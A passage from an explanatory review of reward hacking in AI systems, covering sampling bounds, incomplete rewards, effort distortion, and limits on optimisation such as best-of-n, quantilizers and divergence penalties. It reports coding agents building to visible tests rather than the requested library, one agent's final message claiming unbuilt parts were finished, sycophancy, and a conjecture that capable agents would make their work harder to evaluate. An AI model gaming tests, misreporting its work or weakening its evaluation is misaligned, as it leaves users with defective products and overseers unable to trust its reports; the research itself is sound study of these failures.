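Proposition 5, a lower bound, is the result closest to the testing problem. In the extended version, Nayebi builds the hard case from two agents that disagree mainly about one state, the needle. The first agent gives it probability 0 and the second gives it ν/2, and each spreads the rest equally over the other states. If f measures harm, and is 1 in the needle state and 0 everywhere else, the first agent expects no harm and the second expects ν/2. Nayebi sets the tolerance at ν/8, so the agents cannot ignore the difference.

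The first agent can find the needle only by drawing samples from the second agent's prior. The chance that n samples include it is at most n × ν/2. Nayebi sets δ at 1/4, so the agents must succeed at least three times in four. This requires n × ν/2 to be at least 3/4, so n must be at least 3/(2ν). If the needle has a probability of one in a million, the agent needs at least 750,000 samples. The same arithmetic applies to testers looking for a rare failure.

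Nayebi then lets the needle become rarer as the number of states grows, with ν close to e^−D. The number of samples is then of order e^D:

| Number of states (D) | Samples needed, to order of magnitude (e^D) | Time at a million samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁴ | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 8 minutes |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 160 million years |

Fifty states are few enough to check, since anyone with a list of them could evaluate f in every one almost at once. If all were equally likely, random sampling would also find all of them after about 225 draws on average. The exponential cost comes entirely from the choice of ν. With ν at 0.01, the bound is 150 samples whether there are 20 states or 20 billion. A large state space allows very rare states, but doesn't by itself make any particular dangerous state rare.

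For the same reason, Propositions 3 and 5 reinforce each other less than they might seem to. The number of bits the agents must exchange in Proposition 3 rises with ν, while the number of samples needed in Proposition 5 rises as ν shrinks. With 20 states and ν at e^−20, finding the disagreement takes half a billion samples, but D × ν is about 0.00000004, so the disagreement adds practically nothing to the number of bits.

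The bound also depends on the tolerance being smaller than the needle's probability. If the agents accepted a difference of 0.01, a needle with a probability of one in a million would not matter, because they would already agree. About 18,000 random samples are enough to estimate the average of f to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of states. The needle matters when the harm is so great that even a tiny probability of it counts. Because f runs only from 0 to 1, an ordinary mistake has a value of one billionth if a catastrophe is a billion times worse and has a value of 1. An average accurate to within 0.01 would then give no information about ordinary mistakes and very little about the catastrophe.

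Finally, Proposition 5 applies only to agents that learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling. An agent that already knew about the needle could name it, and naming one state out of 50 takes 6 bits. Likewise, an engineer who suspects that a system will mishandle a leap year can test 29 February directly, so random sampling is most inadequate for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### From missed states to reward hacking

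Nayebi concludes from Propositions 3 and 5 that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", because with large state spaces and finite samples "rare high-loss states are systematically under-covered". In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Nayebi said, "There are no globally unhackable reward functions." The claim about coverage is well supported, at least for random sampling, but it takes several more steps to show that reward hacking is inevitable.

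The propositions are worst-case results: each shows that some objectives and priors require a lot of communication to agree on, so no method can reach agreement with little communication for all of them. A bound on the hardest objective doesn't carry over to every other objective, though Nayebi takes the bounds to apply across all bounded objectives and infers that no reward function is unhackable in practice. Agents need no messages to agree about an objective that has the same value in every state, and an objective that depends on a single yes/no question is almost as easy. A real task could be closer to the needle or to these easy cases.

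The model also lacks what reward hacking requires. Every agent can evaluate the same function f, and they disagree only about which state they are in. There is no separate proxy reward that could be wrong, and no policy that training could push towards a high score. Agents can also be wrong together, since two agents that both give the needle a probability of 0 agree perfectly that there is no danger.

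If a designer corrects a proxy reward wherever testing shows it to be wrong, the remaining errors are in states that the tests missed. In some of these states the reward is too low, so an agent that maximises the proxy has no reason to seek them out. The agent may miss something valuable, but it isn't hacking the reward. The dangerous errors are those where the proxy gives a high reward to something harmful.

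Even then, the agent has to reach the state. If a harmful state comes up once in a million uses during testing and just as rarely afterwards, the system will do harm at that rate, but nothing is exploiting the error. Training can change the rate. If each round of training doubles the odds of a behaviour that the proxy overrates, odds of one in a million become roughly even after 20 rounds, and tests run before training no longer predict how often the behaviour occurs.

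Rarity also gives some protection here, because training cannot reinforce a behaviour that the agent never tries. An agent that explores at random for 100,000 attempts has the same 9.5% chance of finding a one-in-a-million loophole as a tester with 100,000 tests. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that their model exploited its judge only after they had planted junk answers in its training data. The protection weakens with scale, because a training run of 100 million attempts would find the loophole about 100 times. It may also fail with agents that reason about their tasks, since a capable programmer could easily think of a program like Codex's table of stored compiler outputs, even though random exploration would be extremely unlikely to produce one.

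A change of conditions can also make rare errors common, without any optimisation. Suppose a medical chatbot misreads doses in a notation that appears in one test question in a million. If a hospital adopts the chatbot and 1% of the questions there use that notation, it will make about 10,000 errors per million questions instead of one, even though neither the chatbot nor its reward function has changed.

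The sampling argument gives a strong reason to doubt any claim, based on random tests alone, that a reward is correct in every state that matters, though it does not prove that every practical reward function will be hacked. It also adds to the geometric argument by helping to explain why designers are unlikely to find and remove every difference in ranking that makes a proxy hackable. Nayebi accepts that designers could avoid reward hacking in this model if they had enough resources to cover the whole state space. Since they don't, Nayebi advises them to exploit the structure of tasks, concentrate on safety-critical slices of the state space, and test those slices over many turns.

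### Fewer states or cheaper information

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that if a large D is the problem, the next question is when people can make D small. The reader pointed to research on natural latents, which are variables that summarize what many details of a situation have in common. Nayebi agreed and said this fit the paper's call to compress the state space into a small set of clearly structured variables.

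Compression helps by merging rare states with more common ones that call for the same judgement. In the system with 1,000 faults, 100,000 tests reveal fewer than a tenth of the faults if they are unrelated. But if they are all instances of one mistake, such as deleting files without checking for a backup, that mistake shows up about 100 times in those tests, and a single repair could remove all 1,000 faults.

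A summary can also leave out a distinction that matters. If it records which folder the agent deleted but not whether there was a backup, it puts a harmless deletion and a disastrous one into the same state. No reward function that depends only on this summary can assign them different rewards, however many tests the designer runs. Someone therefore has to know which distinctions matter before discarding the others, and the most important ones may involve events that nobody has seen yet.

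The same reader argued that agents could limit the number of relevant states by looking only a short way ahead and following fixed rules, instead of weighing all the consequences of their actions. Nayebi replied that a companion paper on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept human correction, already works much like this. Its four safety objectives test the agent's next step, such as whether it waits for approval and whether the step is reversible. Only the ordinary task reward, which ranks below them, requires long-range predictions. The reader accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI system that was short-sighted in the right way.

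A second reader questioned whether a large number of bits is a problem. In a stage called pretraining, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train them on a particular objective. Human values might be complex and still be almost entirely deducible from that text, in which case developers would only need to point the model to what it had already learned. Nayebi answered that pretraining doesn't get around the lower bound. A pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and it works only if the model has already resolved the same ambiguity during pretraining. The bound therefore applies no matter which stage of training supplies the bits. The reader granted this, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier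 to obtain than others.

Both points are sound, but Nayebi's bound counts bits, while the reader was talking about their price. For a million objectives, one person, one AI system and a tolerance of 0.01, Proposition 1 requires about 27 million bits, up to a constant factor. Pretraining text contains nearly 40 million times as many bits, though most of it has nothing to do with those objectives, so the bound alone gives little reason to think that a million objectives are out of reach. The number of bits required would become prohibitive if people needed a separate objective for each combination of answers to 60 yes/no questions, which would make about 10¹⁸ objectives.

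Pretraining can teach a model about many dangers that are rare in daily life without waiting for them to turn up in tests, because people write about plane crashes and poisonings far more often than they experience them. It helps less with faults peculiar to one system, such as a loophole in its own test suite or an unexpected interaction between two of its tools, because text written before the system existed cannot describe them.

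## Why agents neglect what their evaluation does not measure

Testers who examine the right situation may still measure only part of what matters in it. A test suite may check whether a program gives correct outputs but not whether anyone else could maintain it, which gives a programmer who is short of time a reason to work on the outputs and neglect maintainability. Economists studied this problem in human workers long before anyone studied it in AI.

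*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach what the tests covered. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the more attention one task takes, the harder it is to attend to the others. A bonus for one task therefore encourages work on it but also draws attention away from the rest.

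When only part of a job can be measured, it can be best to offer no bonus at all. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how careful the work is, and a careless job is worthless. For a fixed wage, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and is willing to divide them between speed and care as the homeowner asks. Even a small bonus for punctuality makes hours spent on speed more attractive, so the contractor stops spending any on care. This extreme result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same hours. If doing one made the other easier, a bonus could improve both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest for a steadier wage.

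### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a similar model, in which an AI system's reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the system's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

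In their example, the designers of a content recommendation platform value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the platform starts at 4, 4, 6 and 5, a utility of 19, and its reward counts only revenue and engagement. Fully optimising that reward raises these two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to 0, so the true utility falls to about 14.1.

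A platform that started at 3 of each, a total of 12, would end in the same place and be better off. Neth makes this point in *Against Proxy Optimization* against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, which gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete reward does unlimited harm. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Another is that some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and in many cases it can't. Neth also objects that the first condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although an incomplete reward can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

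Neth's alternative condition is easier to check. Full optimisation leaves people worse off than they started if, for some omitted attribute, every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. The platform that started at 19 meets this condition, because its total could be at most 17.3 with no community well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can avoid the loss by repeatedly changing which attributes the reward includes, as long as the system changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. As Neth points out, designers would then need to be able to measure every attribute at some point, but they usually leave an attribute out because it is hard to measure.

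A reward that increases with everything people value can still lead to a bad outcome if it weighs the attributes wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that such a reward can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, including the worst of these states. On the content platform, the worst one has 10 for revenue and 0 for everything else, half the best total. A reward that gives revenue 100 times the weight of each other attribute leads to a state very close to this, with a total of 10.3. Cross and colleagues do not prove that training is likely to produce such a reward.

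### How effort follows the evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI agents, whatever method developers use to train them. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, and N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation captures only K dimensions, and K is less than N.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
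4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide.
5. With T tools that work together, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact in a way that matters.

Let wᵢ be how much the designers value quality i, and rᵢ the weight it has in the reward if the evaluation measures it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designers' real aims. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if each quality had the following effective weight:

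- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation measures
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it does not

The agent does not need to calculate any of this, as long as its behaviour fits the description. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

Proposition 1 states that the agent puts less effort into every unmeasured quality than is ideal for the designers, and that the true value of its work is below the best achievable. The strict version assumes that every quality gets at least some effort. In the ideal division, the last unit of effort adds the same true value wherever it goes, since otherwise moving effort between qualities would increase the total value. The agent balances its effort in the same way but uses the effective weights. These multiply every true weight by 1 − λ, and the reward then adds some weight back to each measured quality. If an unmeasured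 quality still received its ideal effort, every measured quality would need more than its ideal effort to keep the balance, and the total would exceed the effort the agent has.

Suppose the designers value two qualities equally, with weight 1 each, but the reward gives weight 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Output on each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The effective weights are 1 and 1 − λ. Effort on each quality is then proportional to the square of its effective weight, so at λ = 0.5 the agent puts four times as much effort into the first quality as into the second.

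| λ | Effort on the rewarded quality | Effort on the other quality | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 29% |

Any λ above 0 causes some loss, but the loss may be too small to matter. Its size also depends on how the qualities combine. If the true value were the product of the two outputs, as when a program is useless unless both halves work, the division at λ = 0.9 would lose 80% instead of 23%.

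The comparison is with an ideal that designers may be unable to reach in practice. In this model, they could reach it by removing the reward, because the effective weights would both be 1 − λ and the agent would divide its effort evenly, like the contractor on a fixed wage. But the model fixes total effort, so a reward can't make the agent work harder. The model also leaves out what the agent learns from evaluation, so an evaluation that distorts effort may still be much better than none.

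### An index of distortion

Developers can often compute how a reward model's score changes with each quality, whereas employers can seldom see exactly how a bonus scheme weighs each part of a job. Wang and Huang use this to define a distortion index, Dᵢ, which is the effective weight of a quality divided by its true weight, wᵢ. The index equals λrᵢ/wᵢ + 1 − λ for a measured quality and 1 − λ for an unmeasured one. Developers would estimate the true weights from experts or users, and λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

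Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose designers give accuracy and user satisfaction a weight of 1 each. Human raters often prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, so the learned reward gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and satisfaction 1.5. With λ at 0.5, the index is 0.75 for accuracy and 1.25 for satisfaction. If output is again the square root of effort, the agent spends only 26% of its effort on accuracy, even though the evaluation measures it.

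One of Wang and Huang's rules for reading the index is wrong. They state that a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the two-quality example with λ at 0.5, lowering the reward weight from 1 to 0.9 gives the rewarded quality an index of 0.95, but the agent still gives it 78% of its effort, more than the ideal 50%. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities, so ranking qualities by index is still useful. With square-root output, for instance, actual effort divided by ideal effort is proportional to the square of the index.

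The index also doesn't show which unmeasured quality is worth measuring next, because every unmeasured quality has the same value, 1 − λ. And designers have to think of a quality before they can estimate its weight.

### What coding agents leave undone

Two experiments compare what a coding agent's tests check with what its user asked for. In SpecBench, the visible tests mostly check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. Zhao and colleagues designed the held-out tests to require nothing beyond the written specification, and a reference program for each task passes both sets. Almost every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests. But programs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, whichever of three search procedures the researchers used to choose among drafts.

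Such a gap fits Proposition 1, but it could also arise because combining features is hard. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could already do the work but had lacked a reason or a signal to do it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points as the agents struggled to satisfy more tests of tightly connected code. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. Neglect therefore explains some of the gaps, and difficulty probably explains others.

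Another compiler, 186,000 lines long, was written by Anthropic's Claude under continuous human supervision. It passes the suite its developers used, an established set of more than 900 C programs. Zhao and colleagues found that it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because it passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine features. Nearly all the missing points came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The developers' suite contains only valid programs, so rejecting invalid ones had never affected the score.

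In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined whether a coding agent would neglect the product it was asked to build. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework, as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. They scored each result on 222 tests of the table's behaviour. The tests need a running application, so the researchers ran them on a small demonstration program that was supposed to use the library. A program that used a correct library would pass every test, but so would one that implemented the table itself without using the library.

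Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 three times each under three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run the tests and see which ones failed, but it couldn't see their code. The instructions for one of these two conditions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the instructions for the other omitted this warning. The researchers then checked whether four parts of the table (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) really ran on the library.

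| Condition | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts with library code missing or unused, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | Claude | 165–189 | 0 |
| No access to tests | GPT | 148–173 | 0 |
| Access, with warning | Claude | 222 | 0 |
| Access, with warning | GPT | 161–222 | 6 |
| Access, no warning | Claude | 222 | 4 |
| Access, no warning | GPT | 221–222 | 10 |

Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries. When agents had the tests, the tables worked almost perfectly, but often because the agent had written the behaviour into the demonstration program rather than the library. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT run, while 12 failed in a Claude run whose demonstration program used the library. In another GPT run, the agent wrote a single 1,758-line file and no library,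 yet its final message described the reusable parts as finished. Only one GPT run with access to the tests kept its whole library in use. The agent in that run never ran the tests, and its work passed 161 of them.

Even in the runs where Claude kept the library intact, it neglected other things. Without access to the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run and included the file needed to publish the library. In the six runs with access, it wrote no tests of its own and left out the publishing file.

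The direction of these results fits Wang and Huang's prediction well, since effort moved towards what the tests measured and away from what they didn't. The size of the shift depended on the model and the instructions. All three Claude runs with the warning got a perfect score and produced a working library. However, the sample is small and covers only one task. Neither experiment estimated λ or the designers' weights, so neither tests the distortion index.

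Ma and colleagues distinguish what they saw from reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them. It would still count as reward hacking if the true reward fell, and whether it fell depends on what the user wanted. Letting the agent run the tests made the product worse for someone who mainly wanted reusable parts, but better for someone who wanted a working table, because the libraries built without the tests lacked between 33 and 74 of the required behaviours.

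### Must evaluation miss something?

Wang and Huang consider it undeniable that evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality, except in unusual cases such as formal verification, where a mathematical proof covers everything the specification requires. But having fewer dimensions doesn't in itself cause distortion. The designers' own objective sums all N qualities into one number. If the evaluation were that number, K would be 1, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort ideally.

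Wang and Huang consider a version of this objection in which one judge scores the agent's whole performance. They reply that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if it is the right one. Proposition 1 relies on the stronger assumption that some qualities have no effect on the score, which describes many test suites well. A human or AI judge who reads the whole result may give every quality some weight, and the danger is then that the weights are wrong, as Cross and colleagues describe.

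Some unmeasured qualities also improve as a side effect of rewarding measured ones. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, rewarding accuracy also encourages coherence. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, but argue that some remains as long as part of an unmeasured quality requires separate effort.

The assumption that λ is above 0 is harder to judge. Wang and Huang defend it by arguing that training would be useless if agents didn't respond to evaluation. But λ describes how the agent behaves after training. An agent could respond strongly to evaluation during training, learn what its designers want, and then pursue that even where nobody measures it. Training would then have worked even though λ ended up close to 0. The agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment had not reached that point, since access to the tests changed what they built.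 But λ would not have to be exactly 0 for the loss to be small. In the two-quality example, a λ of 0.1 reduces the true value by only about 0.1%.

### More tools, more to check

Proposition 2 concerns agents with many tools, such as a web browser, a code editor and a database. Connecting one more tool takes a roughly fixed amount of work, but testing how it interacts with t existing tools takes t checks. The number of qualities therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, and evaluating each quality uses at least some fixed amount of it, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls towards zero.

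Suppose there is one quality to check for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, and the developers can check five qualities per tool. If every pair interacts, they can check 50 of 55 qualities with 10 tools, but only 500 of 5,050, or about 10%, with 100 tools. If only one pair in ten interacts, they can check 84% with 100 tools, and coverage falls to 10% at about 1,000 tools.

The assumption that a constant share of tool pairs interact may be too pessimistic. Engineers often design tools so that each one exchanges information with only a few others, and if that number stays fixed, interactions grow only in proportion to the number of tools. The assumption that each quality takes a fixed amount of effort to test is also doubtful. A single test in which an agent uses ten tools together exercises 45 pairs at once, though a failure may not reveal which pair caused it. Automatically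 written tests could reduce the effort further. Wang and Huang write that no deployed agent system has had an evaluation budget that grew with the square of the number of its tools, but if tests took little enough effort, developers might not need one.

SpecBench gives some indirect evidence that coverage falls in practice. Its tasks average 53 visible tests when the reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines and 54 when it has more than 25,000, although programs in the second group are about nine times as long. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores is 21 points in the first group and 100 in the second. But Zhao and colleagues chose the number of tests themselves, and a longer program isn't the same as an agent with more tools. Wang and Huang propose a more direct experiment, giving the same model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation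 doesn't cover.

They also conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit as coverage falls. This doesn't follow from their model. They cite Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion always grows as coverage shrinks, but Proposition 1 shows only that there is some distortion. Take many equally valued qualities, square-root output and λ at 0.5. If each measured quality has a reward weight of 1, the loss almost disappears at very low coverage, because the few measured qualities can't draw much effort away from so many others. If the designers instead keep the total reward weight constant, so that fewer measured qualities share the same total, the loss grows enormously:

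| Share of qualities measured | Loss with a reward weight of 1 each | Loss with a constant total reward weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

The second case may be closer to real training, where an agent's whole reward often comes from a few checks. But it adds an assumption, and the danger comes as much from rewarding a few things strongly as from low coverage.

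### A conjecture about stronger agents

The argument so far treats the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would also spend some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. An agent with little effort to spare gains most by using all of it on the task. As its capacity grows, further work on the task brings diminishing returns, while weakening the evaluation may bring increasing ones. At some level of capability, weakening the evaluation could therefore become more worthwhile than further work on the task. Beyond that level, a more capable agent might produce worse results for its designers.

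Wang and Huang have not proved that such a threshold exists. They assume that the benefit of weakening the evaluation grows with capability, and they have not shown in general that this benefit, once it outweighs the drawbacks, continues to do so. A milder version of the argument is that more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, which evaluators may judge less accurately even if the agents do not try to weaken the evaluation. SpecBench's finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is weak evidence against either version, because a fixed set of tests is as easy to run on a complicated program as on a simple one.

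## Limiting how strongly an imperfect reward is optimised

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every useful proxy reward ranks some pair of policies wrongly. But weak optimisation often improves an agent's behaviour before it reaches policies where the wrong ranking does harm. Developers can therefore try to limit how strongly they optimise the proxy, although every way of doing so gives up some of the improvement that an accurate reward would have allowed.

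### The best of n answers

The simplest form of optimisation, best-of-n selection, involves no training. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The optimisation gets stronger as n increases.

When the highest-scoring of n candidate answers is compared with one fresh answer from the same model, it wins with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. This win rate is 50% for one candidate, 91% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. But the wins are judged by the reward model's scores, and Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Privacy Without Regret* that a high win rate can occur alongside a large loss of true reward.

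Picking the highest-scoring of N answers favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the selected answer's lead in score is real and half is error. Both halves keep growing with N, though slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that when true rewards follow a bell curve, no way of choosing among N answers can gain more than √(2 log N) standard deviations on average. Even with perfect scores, the best of 100 answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Stopping at 100 therefore gives up some true reward, and in this case it prevents no harm, because the average true reward never falls as N grows.

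It does fall if the model occasionally produces an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores above every honest answer. The reward model ranks the honest answers correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Candidates (n) | Win rate by the proxy | Chance of selecting an exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
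| 10 | 91% | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 97% | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63% | 0.37 |

Selecting answers with the same flawed reward model nearly doubles the true reward at n = 31 but makes the answers worse than unselected ones at n = 1,000.

Jain and colleagues state general bounds of this kind, taken from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. Let E be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's own answers. The regret of best-of-n, meaning how much less true reward it earns than some comparison policy, can grow in proportion to E√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because an error of size E√n that affects one answer in n has a root-mean-square size of only E, but n candidates will include such an answer about 63% of the time (see the table).

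No method that samples and scores answers can avoid this loss entirely, because each has cases where its regret is at least ¼E√C. Here C measures how strongly the comparison policy concentrates on a few of the base model's answers. If that policy picks at random from the best tenth, C is 10. In the example, E is about 0.03, so this lower bound is also about 0.03, while E√n reaches 1 at a thousand candidates.

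Best-of-n looks better if the aim is to win comparisons. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible win rate, and argues that win rate is often the more natural goal. Win rate is a poor goal where rare failures do most of the harm, because a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly inferior one.

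### Softer selection

Jain and colleagues add random noise to the scores before picking the highest. Their first purpose was privacy, since the noise hides the judgements of individuals who helped train the reward model. But with the right kind of noise, the method also chooses each candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where a larger τ means weaker optimisation. If exploits score 1.1 in the example and τ is 0.1, then even with unlimited candidates the method selects an exploit only 2.6% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.88. Best-of-31 averages 0.94, but choosing it requires knowing that 31 is the right number of candidates.

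The developer still has to choose τ. The best value in Jain and colleagues' analysis is E/√C, but developers seldom know C. Jain and colleagues therefore also study a cutoff method, which rejects every answer that scores below a cutoff and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. They tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 4,096 candidates per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single unselected answer, for some of their combinations of questions and reward models.

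| Questions | Reward model | Best-of-n | Noisy selection | Cutoff, without privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Oasst | −5.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama | +7.6 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama | +10.8 | +9.1 | +10.7 |
| Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | Llama | −12.7 | +1.9 | +4.7 |
| Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | Armo | +8.4 | +3.4 | +8.2 |

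Noisy selection prevented the losses but gave up some of the gains where plain best-of-n had worked. The cutoff method kept almost all of those gains. The MMLU figures are uncertain by 2 to 4 points. Noisy selection requires tuning both the number of candidates and τ. The Best-of-Poisson method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of candidates at random and achieves nearly the same trade-off with one setting.

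A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction q of the base model's answers, as ranked by the proxy. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model, so the expected harm from any kind of answer is at most 1/q times what the base model causes. With q at 10%, the quantilizer in the example selects an exploit 1% of the time and earns 0.94. The developer doesn't need to know what the exploits look like, only that the base model seldom produces them. But the quantilizer can never do better than the best tenth of what the base model does. The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilizes every step of a long task separately. After three steps at 10%, a harmful sequence of actions may be 1,000 times as likely as under the base model.

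### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Developers can similarly limit training by penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy whose behaviour they know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to such a reference policy. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

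In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate motorway traffic, and the proxy reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter journey times. But the trained cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them never get on. Human drivers almost never stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the correlation doesn't show what happens when a car does.

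Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. Let G be the rise in average proxy reward, and measure both rewards in their standard deviations under the reference policy. The true reward then rises by at least

(1/r) × [G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the visit counts have moved. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy does each thing by how often the reference policy does it, subtracting 1, and averaging the results over the new policy's visits. A policy that keeps to one half of the reference policy's behaviour has a χ² of 1, and one that keeps to a tenth has a χ² of 9. With r at 0.8 and G at 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If reaching the same G required a χ² of 4, the lower bound would be −0.25, and hacking would be possible.

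This suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a smaller penalty for a better correlated proxy. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each action has become. An action that has become 1,000 times likelier contributes 6.9 to this average but 999 to χ². The usual penalty also compares actions rather than visit counts. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that works over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patients' blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

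Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations. On the scale below, 0% is the true reward of the reference policy and 100% is the true reward of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −4,081% | 70% | 84% |
| Insulin dosing | −1,803% | −3% | 86% |
| Pandemic policy | −180% | 1% | 11% |

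Both penalties prevented a collapse, but they also limited improvement, the KL penalty more so. The χ² penalty lost 16% of the possible improvement in the traffic task, 14% in the insulin task and 89% in the pandemic task. The KL penalty lost 30% in the traffic task and practically all of it in the other two. These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a developer who cannot measure true reward could not identify that strength.

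The correlation r is similarly hard to know. Suppose a proxy is perfect except that it ignores a catastrophe, which occurs in one in a million of the reference policy's visits and is 1,000 standard deviations worse than an ordinary outcome. The catastrophe adds as much variance to the true reward as everything else combined, so ignoring it lowers r from 1 to 0.71. But 100,000 random samples would miss the catastrophe about 90% of the time, and the developer would then estimate r as 1 and apply no penalty.

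### Preparing for the worst reward

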